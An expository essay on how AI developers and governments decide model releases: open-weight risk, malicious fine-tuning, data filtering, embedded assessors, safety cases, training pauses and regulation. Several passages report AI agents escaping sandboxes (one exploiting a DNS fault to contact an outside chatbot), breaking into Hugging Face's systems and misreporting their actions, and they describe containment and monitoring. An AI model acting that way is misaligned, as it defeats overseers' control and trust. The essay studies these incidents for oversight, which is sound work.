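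5. **Ask how easily people can defend against the new risk.** Mozilla could shorten the time between publishing a fix in Firefox's code and sending it to users. That would help a lot, and it is probably easier than controlling every open model. Software that updates once a year has no such remedy.

6. **State the assumptions.** The 2024 analysis assumed that defenders would keep having better access to the best tools, and would invest in using them. Glasswing gave some defenders that access. But many open-source maintainers can't keep up with the flaws that Anthropic reports to them, so the second assumption looks shaky.

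The marginal risk for this threat no longer looks low, at least for software that takes weeks or months to update. It is much lower for browsers that update themselves quickly.

The method is useful mainly because it makes people say what they disagree about. Kapoor and colleagues used it to review seven earlier studies of misuse and found the analysis incomplete in six. In their view, those six hadn't shown that open models added risk, though their conclusions might still be right. But for sexual images of real people made without their consent, Kapoor and colleagues found that open models already added considerable risk.

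It doesn't weigh the risks of a release against the benefits, and it can't deal with dangers that nobody has thought of. Kapoor and colleagues also left out AI takeover, which they called speculative.

The answer also depends on which earlier model the new one is compared with. Suppose each new open model is only 5 points better on a hacking test than the best open model before it. Every developer can truthfully say that its own release added little, but after ten releases the public has a model that is 50 points better. Developers could avoid this by also comparing each model with a fixed point, such as the best open model of two years ago. A comparison on release day also doesn't settle how much harm people could do with the model later, so *Frontier Open-Weight AI Risk Management Framework* (2026) proposes setting out in advance what changes would trigger a new evaluation.

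### Can developers make open weights safer?

In August 2025 OpenAI released gpt-oss-120b and gpt-oss-20b, its first open-weight language models since GPT-2. Because people could fine-tune away the safeguards, OpenAI tried before the release to make the larger model as dangerous as it could. *Estimating Worst-Case Frontier Risks of Open-Weight LLMs* (Wallace, Watkins and colleagues, 2025) calls this malicious fine-tuning.

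OpenAI trained one version of gpt-oss on tasks related to creating biological threats, with access to web browsing, and another on capture-the-flag challenges, puzzles in which a hacker breaks into a practice system. Both versions did worse than o3, a closed OpenAI model that was below the level the company calls "High" capability in these areas. In biology, releasing gpt-oss might slightly increase what open models could do. OpenAI's *gpt-oss-120b & gpt-oss-20b Model Card* (2025) adds that another open model already scored at or near the same level on most of the biology tests.

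This is a much better test than asking the unaltered model dangerous questions and counting its refusals. OpenAI has more skill and computing power than nearly any criminal, so its failed attempt is real evidence that criminals would fail too. But OpenAI was judging its own product, tested only two areas, and used the training methods of 2025. The comparison with other open models also has the problem described above, since the next developer could count gpt-oss as part of what was already available.

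Another approach is to keep the model from learning the dangerous material in the first place. *Deep Ignorance* (2025) describes how researchers trained several 6.9-billion-parameter language models from scratch, some of them on data filtered to remove text that could help with biological threats. The researchers then tried to restore the missing knowledge by fine-tuning, as an attacker might.

The filtered models withstood up to 10,000 steps of fine-tuning on 300 million tokens of text about biological threats, more than ten times as much as models with safeguards added after training could withstand. The researchers found no loss of ability on unrelated tasks. However, a filtered model could still use dangerous information if it was given in the prompt or if the model could find it with a search tool.

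The models were also more than 400 times smaller than Kimi K3. A much larger model might infer some of the missing facts from related science that the filter left in, so the result may not hold for frontier models.

Moonshot tried something similar at that scale, but for hacking. It released Kimi K3.1 Pro in October 2026 and the weights on 4 November. According to Constantin (2026), in *Moonshot releases Kimi K3.1 Pro and says it cut its hacking skills*, Moonshot removed material related to cyberattacks from the model's training so that the release would not extend what freely available models can do. It also trained a version with that material left in and gave both versions the same in-house test, in which a model tries to exploit real software flaws.

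| Model | Tasks solved |
| --- | --- |
| Kimi K3, the previous model | 33.3% |
| Kimi K3.1 Pro, as released | 81% |
| DeepSeek V4.1-Flash, a rival open model | 85.7% |
| Kimi K3.1 Pro, without the cuts | 90.5% |

The cuts doubled the share of tasks that the model failed, from 9.5% to 19%, but the released model still solved more than twice as many as K3. Moonshot improved on its previous score by 48 points, compared with the 57 it would have gained without the cuts. K3.1 Pro adds little risk compared with DeepSeek's model, but a lot compared with Moonshot's previous release.

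The filtering probably worked less well here for two reasons. First, Moonshot's announcement of Kimi K3.1 Pro describes it as K3 with much more training on top, so anything K3 had learned about hacking was still there. Second, hacking is closer to a skill than to a body of facts. A model that can understand a large program and fix its bugs has most of the skills needed to exploit them, and Moonshot wanted K3.1 Pro to be excellent at programming. Biology is easier to filter, because a model can be a good assistant with little knowledge of dangerous viruses.

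Moonshot deserves credit for training and testing the unfiltered version, since otherwise nobody would know how little the filtering achieved. A test like OpenAI's would show how much it would cost to recover the missing 9.5 points. I would guess it isn't very expensive.

### How far behind are open models?

Any plan to keep an ability from the public lasts only until someone publishes the weights of a model that has it. *How Far Behind Are Open-Weight Models?* (Raschka, 2026) measures how far an open model trails closed ones by finding the first closed model on public sale that matched its score on a general index of ability. On 3 December 2026, the best open-weight model was Kimi K3.1 Pro, whose score Claude Fable 5.1 had reached 93 days earlier. The best American open-weight model, Amazon Ergo, was 177 days behind.

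Most other estimates of the gap are longer. Epoch AI averages the gap on its capabilities index since January 2026, and Mozilla uses METR's measurements of the length of tasks a model can complete. The Decoder reports an estimate from AISI. *How far behind are open models?* compares results on 17 benchmarks and separates those with public questions from those with secret ones.

| Estimate | Lag of open models |
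| --- | --- |
| Raschka, best open model | 3 months |
| Epoch AI | 4 months |
| Mozilla | 4.4 months |
| AISI | 4 to 7 months |
| Public benchmarks | 4 to 6 months |
| Private benchmarks | 8 to 10 months |

Developers can train on public questions or very similar ones, which makes a model look better than it is. The difference between the last two rows suggests that this raises open models' scores more than closed models' scores, so the open models' true lag in useful ability may be longer than three months.

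The difference matters a great deal to a company that hopes to give defenders a head start. In the earlier example, defenders fixed 200 flaws a week and users took 8 weeks to install each fix. If open models catch up after 13 weeks, users will have installed only the fixes from the first 5 weeks, which cover 1,000 of the 10,000 flaws. If open models take 39 weeks, the installed fixes will cover 6,200.

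Raschka measures open models' lag from the day a closed model went on sale, and notes that companies may have reached the same scores earlier with private models. A company that gives a model to defenders before selling it gains that extra time. Withholding the model may also lengthen the lag, because rivals can't distil a model they can't use. The Decoder reports that the American science adviser Michael Kratsios accused Moonshot of distilling Anthropic's Fable to improve Kimi K3. If that is true, open models catch up so fast partly because closed models are on sale.

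So a developer that withholds a model can reasonably expect to gain several months, perhaps most of a year. It can't expect to keep an ability from the public for good unless the developers of open models hold back too. Moonshot's cuts show that at least one of them is willing to do so slightly. The Decoder reports that AISI warned that the growing hacking abilities of open models create "a persistent and irreversible risk of misuse".

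Outside researchers can already freely study and modify Kimi, which is only a few months behind the best models. This weakens the case for publishing the best models' weights. But researchers can't learn from Kimi whether Claude or GPT has a problem of its own.

### Giving the weights to researchers only

One compromise is to give the weights only to researchers. Meta tried this in February 2023 with LLaMA, a family of language models with up to 65 billion parameters. It considered researchers' applications case by case, and the licence allowed only non-commercial use. About a week after the announcement, someone posted a link on the forum 4chan that let anyone download the models.

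Meta could ask websites to take down the LLaMA weights, but people were already passing copies to each other directly. Kapoor and colleagues cite LLaMA as evidence that restrictions on who may have a model's weights are hard to enforce, so weights released under them may in effect be public.

A leak was always likely with so many recipients, as it is when many people learn of a software flaw before it is fixed. A company could instead send the weights to three trusted laboratories with good security, but that would exclude most of the researchers the compromise was supposed to help.

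The leak did no obvious great harm, because LLaMA wasn't very dangerous, and Meta let almost anyone download its successor a few months later. With a model like Mythos Preview, a leak within a week would have cut the head start to less than a week.

### Bringing researchers to the model

Structured access avoids this problem by keeping the weights with the developer. Casper and colleagues suggest research interfaces that give much more access than an ordinary account does. In one version, auditors experiment freely with a mock model and mock data. Once their test works, they submit it to the developer, who runs it on the real model.

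This is difficult because the answers to some requests would let a researcher reconstruct the weights. A developer has to be able to refuse those requests, but it could give the same reason for refusing a test that might embarrass it. Casper and colleagues therefore want a procedure for having someone other than the developer settle such disputes. They suggest that auditors who need unrestricted access work in a secure room on the developer's premises. They compare this with the International Atomic Energy Agency, which employs more than 300 inspectors to visit nuclear facilities.

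Most researchers will never get into such a room, and some risk a lawsuit or a ban for testing a model through an ordinary account. Companies' terms of use often forbid attempts to get around safeguards, which is what a good safety test does. *A Safe Harbor for AI Evaluation and Red Teaming* (Longpre, Kapoor and colleagues, 2024) proposed that companies promise not to sue researchers or close their accounts if they test in good faith and report their findings responsibly.

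A company can easily promise not to sue researchers, but a promise not to suspend their accounts is harder to keep, because a researcher looking for a jailbreak looks just like a criminal doing the same. Longpre and colleagues suggest that universities or other independent bodies could vouch for researchers in advance, and that those who lose an account should be able to appeal. Companies should offer these protections whatever else they decide. But the protections only help people who already have access, so they do nothing for research on activations or on models that aren't on sale.

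Deep outside access also has dangers. OpenAI has disclosed incidents in which its models reached the public internet during hacking tests by outside organisations. In tests by the security company Irregular, the models were supposed to be isolated from the internet. AISI had deliberately allowed internet access, and had switched off the classifiers to see what the model could really do. Testers who remove a model's safeguards need containment as good as the developer's own, which is another reason to have them work on the developer's premises.

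### OpenAI's embedded assessors

The four organisations that OpenAI invited in November 2026 have this kind of access, though less of it than OpenAI had seemed to promise. In September, after Anthropic pledged to give embedded evaluators the same access as employees, Altman said that OpenAI would do the same. Transluce's *Announcing an Embedded Assessment Pilot with OpenAI* states that the access Transluce received is not comparable to an employee's.

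Transluce's staff have six weeks, starting in early December. They can use a few models, including at least one that OpenAI has not released, and read the reasoning those models write before answering. They can also examine some of OpenAI's alignment tests and ask for more access, which OpenAI may refuse. OpenAI approves the staff who take part and pays for the computing power, but Transluce takes no fee.

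Apollo Research's *A Pilot Towards Embedded Evaluations* (2026) describes a team of six who will spend four months looking for signs that models try to subvert the controls on themselves or their successors. METR will study misaligned behaviour in OpenAI's largest reinforcement learning run so far, using versions of the model saved during training. Nobody could do that with the finished weights alone. Goodfire, which specialises in studying models' internals, will mainly report to OpenAI's own researchers. In *OpenAI Somewhat Embeds Good Evaluators* (2026), Mowshowitz thinks this arrangement looks a lot like contract work.

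The terms of publication matter as much as access. Transluce controls what its report says, but OpenAI sees the report first and can ask Transluce to remove confidential information. Apollo has a similar arrangement, with the useful condition that OpenAI can't ask it to cut a finding simply because the finding is unfavourable. Apollo can't publish what it learned from talking to employees unless OpenAI formally confirms it or Apollo can establish it independently. Both Transluce and Apollo may tell readers how the restrictions affected their conclusions.

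*OpenAI sets out what safety assessors should test* (Constantin, 2026) reports that OpenAI also wants time to fix the problems assessors find before the assessors publish them. This delay makes sense for a jailbreak, which criminals could use before OpenAI fixes it, but less sense for a finding that a model deceives its monitors, which the public should hear about even if nobody knows how to fix it.

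The worst restriction bars Transluce from publishing any results about models that OpenAI uses only internally. Those are the company's strongest models, and they might shape their successors before anyone outside has heard of them. The full report goes to the Safety and Security Committee of the OpenAI Foundation's board, so somebody other than the executives will read it. But the committee belongs to the organisation being examined, and the public will have to trust it to act.

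NPR's *OpenAI announces new AI safety program; researchers worry it won't be enough* (2026) reports that many safety researchers think the programme falls far short of the promise. Mowshowitz agrees, but is glad the programme exists, since nobody forced OpenAI to create it. I think that is about right. The assessors can examine training records and unreleased models, which open weights would not have given them. Their main handicap is the restriction on what they may say afterwards.

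Transluce also depends on OpenAI's goodwill. The two intend to follow this pilot with a more complete assessment in early 2027, and an assessor that hopes to be invited back has some reason to soften its criticism. Transluce has promised to publish what it asked for and what OpenAI refused, which will at least let others judge how much freedom it had.

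## How do companies decide what to release, and who can overrule them?

The board committee that oversees OpenAI's decisions about which models to release will also read Transluce's full report. Before a decision reaches the board, the company's staff have tested the model and used it in their own work. OpenAI described these steps in November 2026 in *Managing frontier AI risk*, and Anthropic has a comparable process under its Responsible Scaling Policy. Both companies wrote their own rules and can change them.

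### From training to release at OpenAI

OpenAI takes a model through research, internal deployment and external deployment, with a safety review before each move to the next stage. The Japanese news site 日本時事新聞 describes this process in detail in *OpenAI、開発中AIの安全策を3段階で公表 訓練はネット遮断、停止は35秒以内* (2026). OpenAI uses four kinds of protection throughout: alignment training, limits on what the model can access, filters that block dangerous requests or actions, and monitoring. It expects each to fail sometimes and wants the others to limit the damage when one does.

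During research, OpenAI relies mainly on containment, because it doesn't yet trust alignment training to prevent harm by itself. It trains frontier models on systems with no internet connection and uses its strongest models to search for ways out. If monitors detect that a model has reached the internet, they automatically stop the job and alert security staff.

OpenAI also tests the model's alignment during this stage. Its *How we measure alignment* (2026) groups the methods into fixed tests for known risks, monitoring of what models do in training and in real use, and audits in which testers try hard to provoke bad behaviour. Fixed tests are easy to repeat on every new version, but they only cover problems somebody has thought of, and a model may recognise them as tests.

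Employees then start using the model in ordinary work. OpenAI treats this as a large increase in risk, since the model can now reach the internet and the company's Slack messages, source code and computer systems. Before allowing this, the company tests whether the model gets around security restrictions, and replays records of past programming work to see how the model would have behaved. It also installs the classifiers it plans to use for the public version and monitors everything the model does.

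Staff use can reveal problems that earlier tests missed. In *Safety and alignment in an era of long-horizon models* (2026), OpenAI described giving a limited number of employees access to a model built for long tasks. The model failed in ways the existing tests had not covered, so OpenAI paused access. The company then built new tests from those failures, began monitoring whole tasks instead of single actions, and restored limited access. This supports METR's argument for testing before internal use, but also shows that such testing isn't enough. A company should probably widen access among its own staff in stages, as it does with the public.

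Before a public release, OpenAI runs more safety tests and automated attacks on the safeguards, and reviews the alarms from internal use. Outside testers examine its most capable models. OpenAI publishes the results in a system card. After the release, it looks for misuse across many accounts, which can reveal patterns that a single conversation would not.

The April 2025 version of OpenAI's *Preparedness Framework* defines two levels of dangerous capability. The company won't release a model that reaches the "High" level until safeguards "sufficiently minimize" the risks. At the "Critical" level, it requires such safeguards during development too, even if it has no plans to release the model. The Safety Advisory Group, made up of senior staff, recommends safeguards, OpenAI's leadership accepts or rejects them, and a board committee provides oversight. OpenAI's executives can therefore overrule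 their safety advisers, and within the company only the board has authority over the executives.

### Anthropic's voluntary policy

Anthropic describes its Responsible Scaling Policy as a voluntary framework. The current version, 3.4, took effect on 8 July 2026. Anthropic regularly publishes Risk Reports under the policy. If it releases a model significantly more capable than those in the latest report, it has to explain how the new model changes the analysis.

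Claude Mythos Preview was the first model to go through this process. One of Anthropic's thresholds was AI good enough at research to compress two years of progress into one. Anthropic concluded that Mythos Preview fell short of this threshold, but with less confidence than for any earlier model.

The policy was firmer in 2023, when Anthropic committed not to train models beyond certain levels of capability until it had adequate safeguards. It dropped that commitment in version 3, in February 2026, and Kaplan told Time that stopping while competitors went ahead would help nobody. Nine months later, Anthropic postponed training its next model even though its competitors were continuing. The delay is to the company's credit, but readers could not have predicted it from the policy.

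### What is a safety case?

A safety case is a structured argument, backed by evidence, that a system is safe enough for a particular use. *Safety Cases for Frontier AI*, from the Centre for the Governance of AI, points out that aviation and nuclear power already use them. Feakins, Habli and Morgan (2026), in *Clear, Compelling Arguments*, add that the argument should be defensible, meaning a critic can examine it step by step.

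A list of test scores leaves readers to work out why good scores should mean that the system is safe. Anthropic's *Risk Report* (2026), published in August, comes much closer to explaining this. Its section on misaligned models sets out eight claims. The first is that the models are unlikely to have strong abilities that Anthropic hasn't noticed. The third is that severe and pervasive misalignment is "very unlikely" to have escaped detection. A critic can accept the first claim and still dispute the third.

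Anthropic gives four reasons for the third claim, and rates misalignment of this kind as only "unlikely" or "somewhat unlikely" on each of them. Several moderate reasons can add up to a strong conclusion, but only if they don't all depend on the same assumption. Suppose a reviewer starts out thinking there is an even chance of hidden misalignment, and then sees four pieces of evidence, each four times as likely if the model is fine. If the four are independent, the chance of misalignment falls to

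1 / (1 + 4^4) ≈ 0.4%.

But if a model that can fake one piece of evidence can fake all four, the last three add nothing, and the chance is 1 / (1 + 4) = 20%. These numbers are invented, but a reviewer of a real safety case should also ask what could make all the evidence wrong at once.

OpenAI calls safety cases an aspiration and admits that they will be hard to make as rigorous for AI as for aircraft, because each new level of capability brings behaviour nobody has seen before. A newly trained model has no failure record like the one an aircraft engineer can look up for a type of valve.

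OpenAI's guidelines include some good ways to stop a training team from approving its own work. According to *OpenAI发布AI训练安全准则*, 卜's article for the Chinese financial news site Wallstreetcn, someone from another team looks for flaws in the argument, estimates the risk separately, and writes a dissent report that the training team has to answer. The head of research, the head of safety and the chief scientist then review the case, and any one of them can veto the run. If nobody acknowledges an urgent safety alert in time, training pauses automatically.

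A single veto is a much stronger check than the advisory role the Preparedness Framework gives OpenAI's safety group. But everyone who holds a veto works for OpenAI, and the company was still putting the guidelines into practice when it published them in September.

### Five developers compared

The table compares how five developers restrict their models. The entries for Google DeepMind and Meta come from the safety frameworks they published in 2025, and those for the Chinese company Moonshot come mostly from its release of Kimi K3.1 Pro.

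| | Anthropic | OpenAI | Google DeepMind | Meta | Moonshot |
| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| What triggers a restriction | Its overall assessment of risk, with some capability thresholds | "High" or "Critical" capability | "Critical capability levels", for example in hacking or AI research | "High" or "critical" risk that the model uniquely enables an attack | Decided model by model; for K3.1 Pro, skill at hacking |
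| Who decides | Chief executive and Responsible Scaling Officer | Leadership, advised by a safety group; a board committee oversees | Internal councils, which review a safety case | A leadership team | The company, plus Chinese regulators for public chatbots |
| Is internal use covered? | Yes, with a review before wide staff use | Yes, with tests and monitoring | Large-scale use, for some capabilities | Yes, access shrinks to a small team | No known rule |
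| Are weights published? | No | Only for gpt-oss and some older models | Not for Gemini, but for the smaller Gemma models | For Llama, but not for Muse Spark at its launch | Yes |
| What is disclosed | System cards, Risk Reports | System cards, incident reports | Model cards, some risk reports | The framework, with model reports varying | Some test results, including for an unfiltered version |

Meta's release decisions depend partly on a judgement about marginal risk, meaning the risk a model adds beyond what existing tools already allow. A model counts as high-risk only if it would significantly help someone carry out an attack, and as critical only if it would uniquely enable one. A competitor's release can therefore lower the rating of Meta's next model even if the model itself doesn't change.

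Since 2023, China has required companies to file their algorithms with the authorities and pass a security assessment before offering generative AI to the public there, if the service could influence public opinion. The authorities are mainly concerned with political content, and the rules don't apply to models that a company uses only for its own research.

### When written rules don't settle the decision

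Anthropic withheld Mythos Preview although its policy would have let the company sell it. OpenAI, by contrast, put Astra on sale even though it was the company's first model rated Critical, the highest danger level in its framework. In *Path to Astra*, published on 1 September 2026, OpenAI concluded that the model could find unknown security flaws and exploit them across many well-protected systems without a person guiding each step.

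OpenAI's rules allowed it to release Astra. The framework required OpenAI to strengthen its safeguards. It allows the release of a Critical model if the safeguards sufficiently minimise the risk, and people at OpenAI decided that the new ones did. But the framework sets no numerical threshold for "sufficiently", so a more cautious company could have applied the same rule to the same test results and kept Astra private.

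Companies also keep changing their rules. Anthropic's policy went through versions 3.2, 3.3 and 3.4 in ten weeks. By August the company had changed its thresholds for automated AI research and for new biological and chemical weapons. That same month, OpenAI admitted that its safety rules were out of date and that it was rewriting them, according to eWeek's *OpenAI Overhauls AI Safety Controls as Models Reach ‘Critical’ Cyber Threshold* (2026).

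Some changes to thresholds are unavoidable, since one written for last year's models may turn out to be vague or impossible to measure. But a company isn't really bound by a threshold it can move just as its models approach it. Anthropic makes changes easier to judge by publishing marked-up copies of its policy that show what changed in each version. It would help even more if a company that loosened a threshold had to apply the old one to its next model.

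### OpenAI's pauses in August and September

OpenAI paused some of its work twice in the summer and autumn of 2026. The first pause followed the July incident in which its models broke into Hugging Face's systems. On 18 August it announced that it had halted reinforcement learning for two weeks on models it intended to release, and SecurityWeek's *OpenAI Overhauls Model Security With Sandboxing, 30-Minute Alerts, and Training Pauses* reports that the largest planned run stayed on hold. Work restarted in stages. Help Net Security's *OpenAI puts major frontier AI training run on hold over cyber risks* reports that a significant number of jobs were still waiting for secure systems, and that safety and alignment research had priority.

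The second pause began with an incident on 20 September, when an agent practising search tasks in a supposedly sealed training environment contacted a chatbot outside the company. The agent found a fault in how the environment handled DNS, the system that translates website names into numerical addresses, and used it to send the chatbot questions. 日本時事新聞 reports that OpenAI's monitors noticed within 15 minutes and that a person began looking at the alert 3 minutes later. OpenAI stopped the job about two and a half hours after that.

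From 20 September to 1 October, OpenAI stopped training and evaluating its most capable models. It investigated the cause and added two independent layers of blocking. The monitors had worked well, but the response took two and a half hours, long enough for an agent to do a great deal. OpenAI can now cut off a job's output within 35 seconds of an order to stop, but somebody must first give that order. The automatic stop for models that reach the internet is therefore the more important improvement.

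The pause lasted eleven days, enough time for OpenAI's pretraining loss to improve by about 0.005 at its recent rate of 0.156 a year. The gap between GPT-6.2 Astra and the unreleased model of November is 0.029, roughly six times as much. So the pause shows that OpenAI can stop when it finds a specific fault it knows how to repair, but not whether it would stop for six months over a problem nobody could fix.

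In the last days of September, OpenAI also halted the public rollout of a new model. This decision was separate from the training pause, which would have been necessary even if OpenAI had no customers. The concerns were whether the model did only what users had authorised and told them accurately what it had done. Those faults matter a lot in an agent with access to somebody's files and accounts.

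Academics quoted in the Science Media Centre's *expert reaction to news that Open AI has halted roll out* mostly approved of OpenAI's decision. Andrea Baronchelli of City St George's, University of London, found it peculiar that anyone debated it, because nobody would ask whether a carmaker should sell a car whose brakes sometimes fail. He also noted that OpenAI had not released enough information for outsiders to tell how likely the model was to cause harm. Fazl Barez of the University of Oxford welcomed the decision too, but wanted independent oversight so that such choices don't depend on a company's voluntary process. He warned that training a model to do better on the test it failed doesn't necessarily fix the underlying problem.

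### Money on both sides

A company that delays a release gives up revenue, while much of the harm it prevents would have fallen on other people. Suppose three more months of testing would cost a company $500 million in sales and remove a 2% chance of an attack that does $50 billion of damage. The testing prevents $1 billion of expected damage, so it is well worth doing. But if the company would have to pay for only a tenth of the damage, waiting costs it $500 million and saves it an expected $100 million. It would then wait only if its leaders had unusual principles, or if a worried board or a government made it wait.

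The opposite suspicion is that companies exaggerate the danger of their models to make them sound impressive. Claims of danger have attracted attention since OpenAI withheld GPT-2, and calling one model too dangerous to sell is good advertising for the next. Investors can also respond well to caution. Shares in the newly listed Anthropic jumped after its announcement of 30 November 2026, according to Nolan's (2026) article for Fortune, *Anthropic hits pause on the release of its next AI model*.

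News outlets emphasized different parts of that announcement. *Anthropic is pausing the release of advanced AI models to improve safety* (Eadicicco, 2026) led with a pause in the general release of new advanced models. *Anthropic CEO reveals training delay, calls for AI guardrails in new essay* (Lotz, 2026) led with a delay in training. That delay moved the start of pretraining from November to January, according to Slashdot's *Anthropic Delays Its Next AI Model As Amodei Calls For Laws* (2026). It is the stronger measure, since a pause in releases alone would widen the gap between the models used inside the company and those available to the public.

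Investors may have pushed up the share price because they were impressed by the hint of a very strong model, or relieved that the company was less likely to cause a disaster and be sued for it, so the rise doesn't show that the announcement was a publicity stunt. It does show that restraint cost Anthropic less than it seemed to, at least that day. A company whose current products are selling well can also afford to wait longer than one that is behind.

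Amodei says Anthropic has often given up revenue or a large part of its commercial lead for its mission. He also thinks responsible behaviour can benefit a company commercially. When new employees chose Anthropic because of one of its safety practices, he asked them to tell the companies they had turned down. Almost every time, after a few had done so, those companies became more interested in the practice. He calls this a "Race to the Top", and grants that it works best for the leading company, whose success also speeds up the whole field.

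Critics see that last point as the main problem. In *Anthropic har aktiverat en del av sitt säkerhetsramverk inför börsintroduktionen* (2026), the Swedish site Techkoll summarises a Financial Times report that Anthropic had activated part of its Responsible Scaling Policy just before its stock market listing. The Future of Life Institute and its chair, Max Tegmark, condemned the company for racing towards AI that can build itself. Denis Newman-Griffis of the University of Sheffield told the Science Media Centre that the more AI companies talk about slowing down, the less change people see.

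Newton (2026), in *The AI warnings are coming from inside the lab*, takes the more useful position that AI companies are "lousy messengers" on safety but that it would be foolish to ignore them. A warning can be both sincere and profitable, so a company's motives don't settle whether it is true. Outsiders can instead ask what the company has given up and whether anyone independent has checked the claim. The claims about Mythos Preview are well supported on both counts, because Anthropic gave up general sales of the model and the British government's testers confirmed much of what it could do. The reasons for OpenAI's halted rollout are harder to judge, since outsiders had little except the company's account.

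### The order against Fable 5 and Mythos 5

In June 2026 the US government overruled a company's decision to release a model. Anthropic had launched Claude Fable 5 on 9 June and given chosen partners the less restricted Mythos 5. According to *Fable's Return and Fallout*, published by the education company DeepLearning.AI, Amazon researchers then used Fable 5 to get information on how to carry out a cyberattack.

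On 12 June the Commerce Department ordered Anthropic to suspend access to both models for all foreign nationals. It used its export control powers, which can also cover giving controlled technology to a foreigner inside the United States. The order therefore applied to foreign customers inside the country as well as abroad, and to Anthropic's own foreign employees. The law firm Greenberg Traurig's client note, *AI Company Anthropic Suspends Access to Claude Fable 5, Claude Mythos 5*, calls it the first known use of US export controls on a particular frontier model for national security reasons.

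Anthropic switched off both models for everyone the same day instead of trying to sort its users by nationality. Older models such as Claude Opus 4.8 remained available.

The company objected that the government was worried about a narrow way around Fable 5's safeguards and had not justified its position in detail in writing. It also argued that any sufficiently capable model, including Opus 4.8 and models from other companies, could have found the same flaw and written an attack on it. If this argument about marginal risk is right, suspending Fable 5 protected almost nobody, because attackers could switch to a model that was still available.

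The objection is fairly strong for the flaw that Amazon's researchers used, but weaker for the model as a whole, because a trick that gets past the safeguards on an easy task might also work on harder tasks that Opus 4.8 can't do. Outsiders couldn't tell whether the trick was as narrow as Anthropic claimed. If the government had evidence that the trick worked more broadly, it should have given Anthropic that evidence in writing.

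An export control was also poorly suited to this risk. An American criminal is just as dangerous as a foreign one, but the order itself restricted only foreigners. It also took Mythos 5 away from the Glasswing partners who were using it to find and repair flaws, which slowed their defensive work.

Negotiations took a little over two weeks. On 26 June the government let Anthropic restore Mythos 5 to selected government organisations, and Commerce Secretary Howard Lutnick cited "significant progress" in a letter to the company. Anthropic added a safeguard that blocked more requests about hacking and passed them to Opus 4.8. The Commerce Department lifted the controls on 30 June, and Fable 5 returned the next day.

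The new safeguard is hard to reconcile with Anthropic's objection. If Opus 4.8 could write the same attack, passing the request to that model would not by itself prevent it. Either the older model was less capable of this than Anthropic had suggested, or the change did little about the case that started the dispute. The change did affect ordinary users, some of whom complained that Fable 5 now refused basic biology questions and restricted routine programming. Anthropic promised to get better at telling misuse from legitimate work.

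### The preview of GPT-5.6

*Fable’s Return and Fallout* reports that the government required a restricted preview of the three GPT-5.6 models before OpenAI could release them widely in July. Reviewing a model before release is much less disruptive than suspending it afterward, because no customer has yet built anything on it. It is also safer, since testers can find a problem before criminals do.

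A review before release needs a standard, though, and companies did not know what would count as passing. DeepLearning.AI, whose founder Andrew Ng sits on Amazon's board, criticised the interventions as ad hoc. It doubted that governments should intervene in releases at all, but argued that if they do, companies need to know the rules in advance. Otherwise, the only firms to pass may be the few that are good at negotiating with officials.

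Governments don't always push companies to be more cautious. In February the Pentagon labelled Anthropic a "supply-chain risk" because it would not provide a version of its model without limits on mass surveillance and autonomous weapons. Within five months, another part of the government suspended Anthropic's models because their safeguards were too weak. This inconsistency is a reason to have a technical body review models against published standards. OpenAI has similarly asked for stronger public institutions that can test models before deployment.

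### What the law requires before release

California, New York and the European Union have passed laws specifically for companies that train AI models, but Congress didn't write export controls with those models in mind.

Since 1 January 2026, California's SB 53 has covered developers of models trained with more than 10^26 operations. They must publish a short report on a new model's intended uses, and any restrictions on them, by the time they release it. Developers with annual revenue above $500 million must also summarise their assessment of catastrophic risk, say how far outside evaluators took part, and publish and follow a safety framework. The state can fine a company up to $1 million for breaking its own framework or lying about catastrophic risk, but it doesn't approve releases and can't use SB 53 to stop one.

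SB 53 also covers a company's internal use of its models. In its framework, a large developer must explain how it decides whether to use a model extensively in its own work and how it manages the risk that the model will evade oversight. Every three months, or on another reasonable schedule, the company sends the state's Office of Emergency Services a summary of its assessments of catastrophic risk from internal use. The public doesn't automatically see these summaries. The developer must report a critical safety incident within 15 days, or within 24 hours if people are in imminent danger.

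New York's RAISE Act takes effect on 1 January 2027, so it did not bind anyone during the events of 2026. The legislature first passed a much stronger version, which would have barred large developers from releasing models that created an unreasonable risk of critical harm. Governor Kathy Hochul signed the bill on the condition that lawmakers amend it, and the amended Act closely follows California's law, including on internal use. Developers will have 72 hours to report an incident to a new office in the state's Department of Financial Services. Fines can reach $1 million for a first violation and $3 million for later ones.

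The EU AI Act has applied to general-purpose models since August 2025. A provider must have technical documentation and a copyright policy, and publish a summary of its training data. A model trained with more than 10^25 operations is presumed to pose "systemic risk". Its provider must notify the European Commission within two weeks of the model reaching that level, or of learning that it will. The provider must also test the model, including by simulating attacks on it, reduce the risks it finds, secure the model and report serious incidents. Companies that have signed the EU's voluntary code of practice promise to give the Commission a detailed safety report by the time they release such a model.

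A provider does not need approval from a European official before releasing a model. But since August 2026 the European Commission has been able to order a provider to restrict, withdraw or recall a model, and to fine the provider up to 3% of its worldwide turnover or €15 million, whichever is higher.

| | California SB 53 | New York RAISE Act | EU AI Act |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| In force for frontier models | January 2026 | January 2027 | August 2025, with fines from August 2026 |
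| Training threshold | 10^26 operations | 10^26 operations | 10^25 operations for systemic risk |
| Needed by release | Published report on the model and its risks | Much the same | Documentation, tests and measures against risk |
| Internal use | Published rules and regular summaries to the state | Much the same | Largely outside the Act if purely internal |
| Can officials block or withdraw a model? | No | No | They can't require approval first, but can restrict or withdraw it |

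The European law regulates public models more strictly than private ones. It exempts research and development before a model goes on the market. It also exempts a model that a company uses purely for internal processes, if those processes aren't essential to a product for other people and don't affect anyone's rights. A company could therefore avoid most of its European duties by keeping its best model for its own research, where a misaligned model could shape its successors. California requires less before a release, but it does require companies to report the risks of internal use.

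Training thresholds leave another gap, since most of the Claude models released in 2026 fell below the American one. All those trained with more than 10^25 operations still meet the European one. Companies can cover the gap voluntarily. In May, OpenAI (2026) published its *Frontier Governance Framework*, which uses the legal thresholds, to show how it meets the California and EU rules. OpenAI's older Preparedness Framework doesn't depend on those thresholds, so the company can apply its stricter safeguards to a small model that turns out to be dangerous, though no American state can make it do so.
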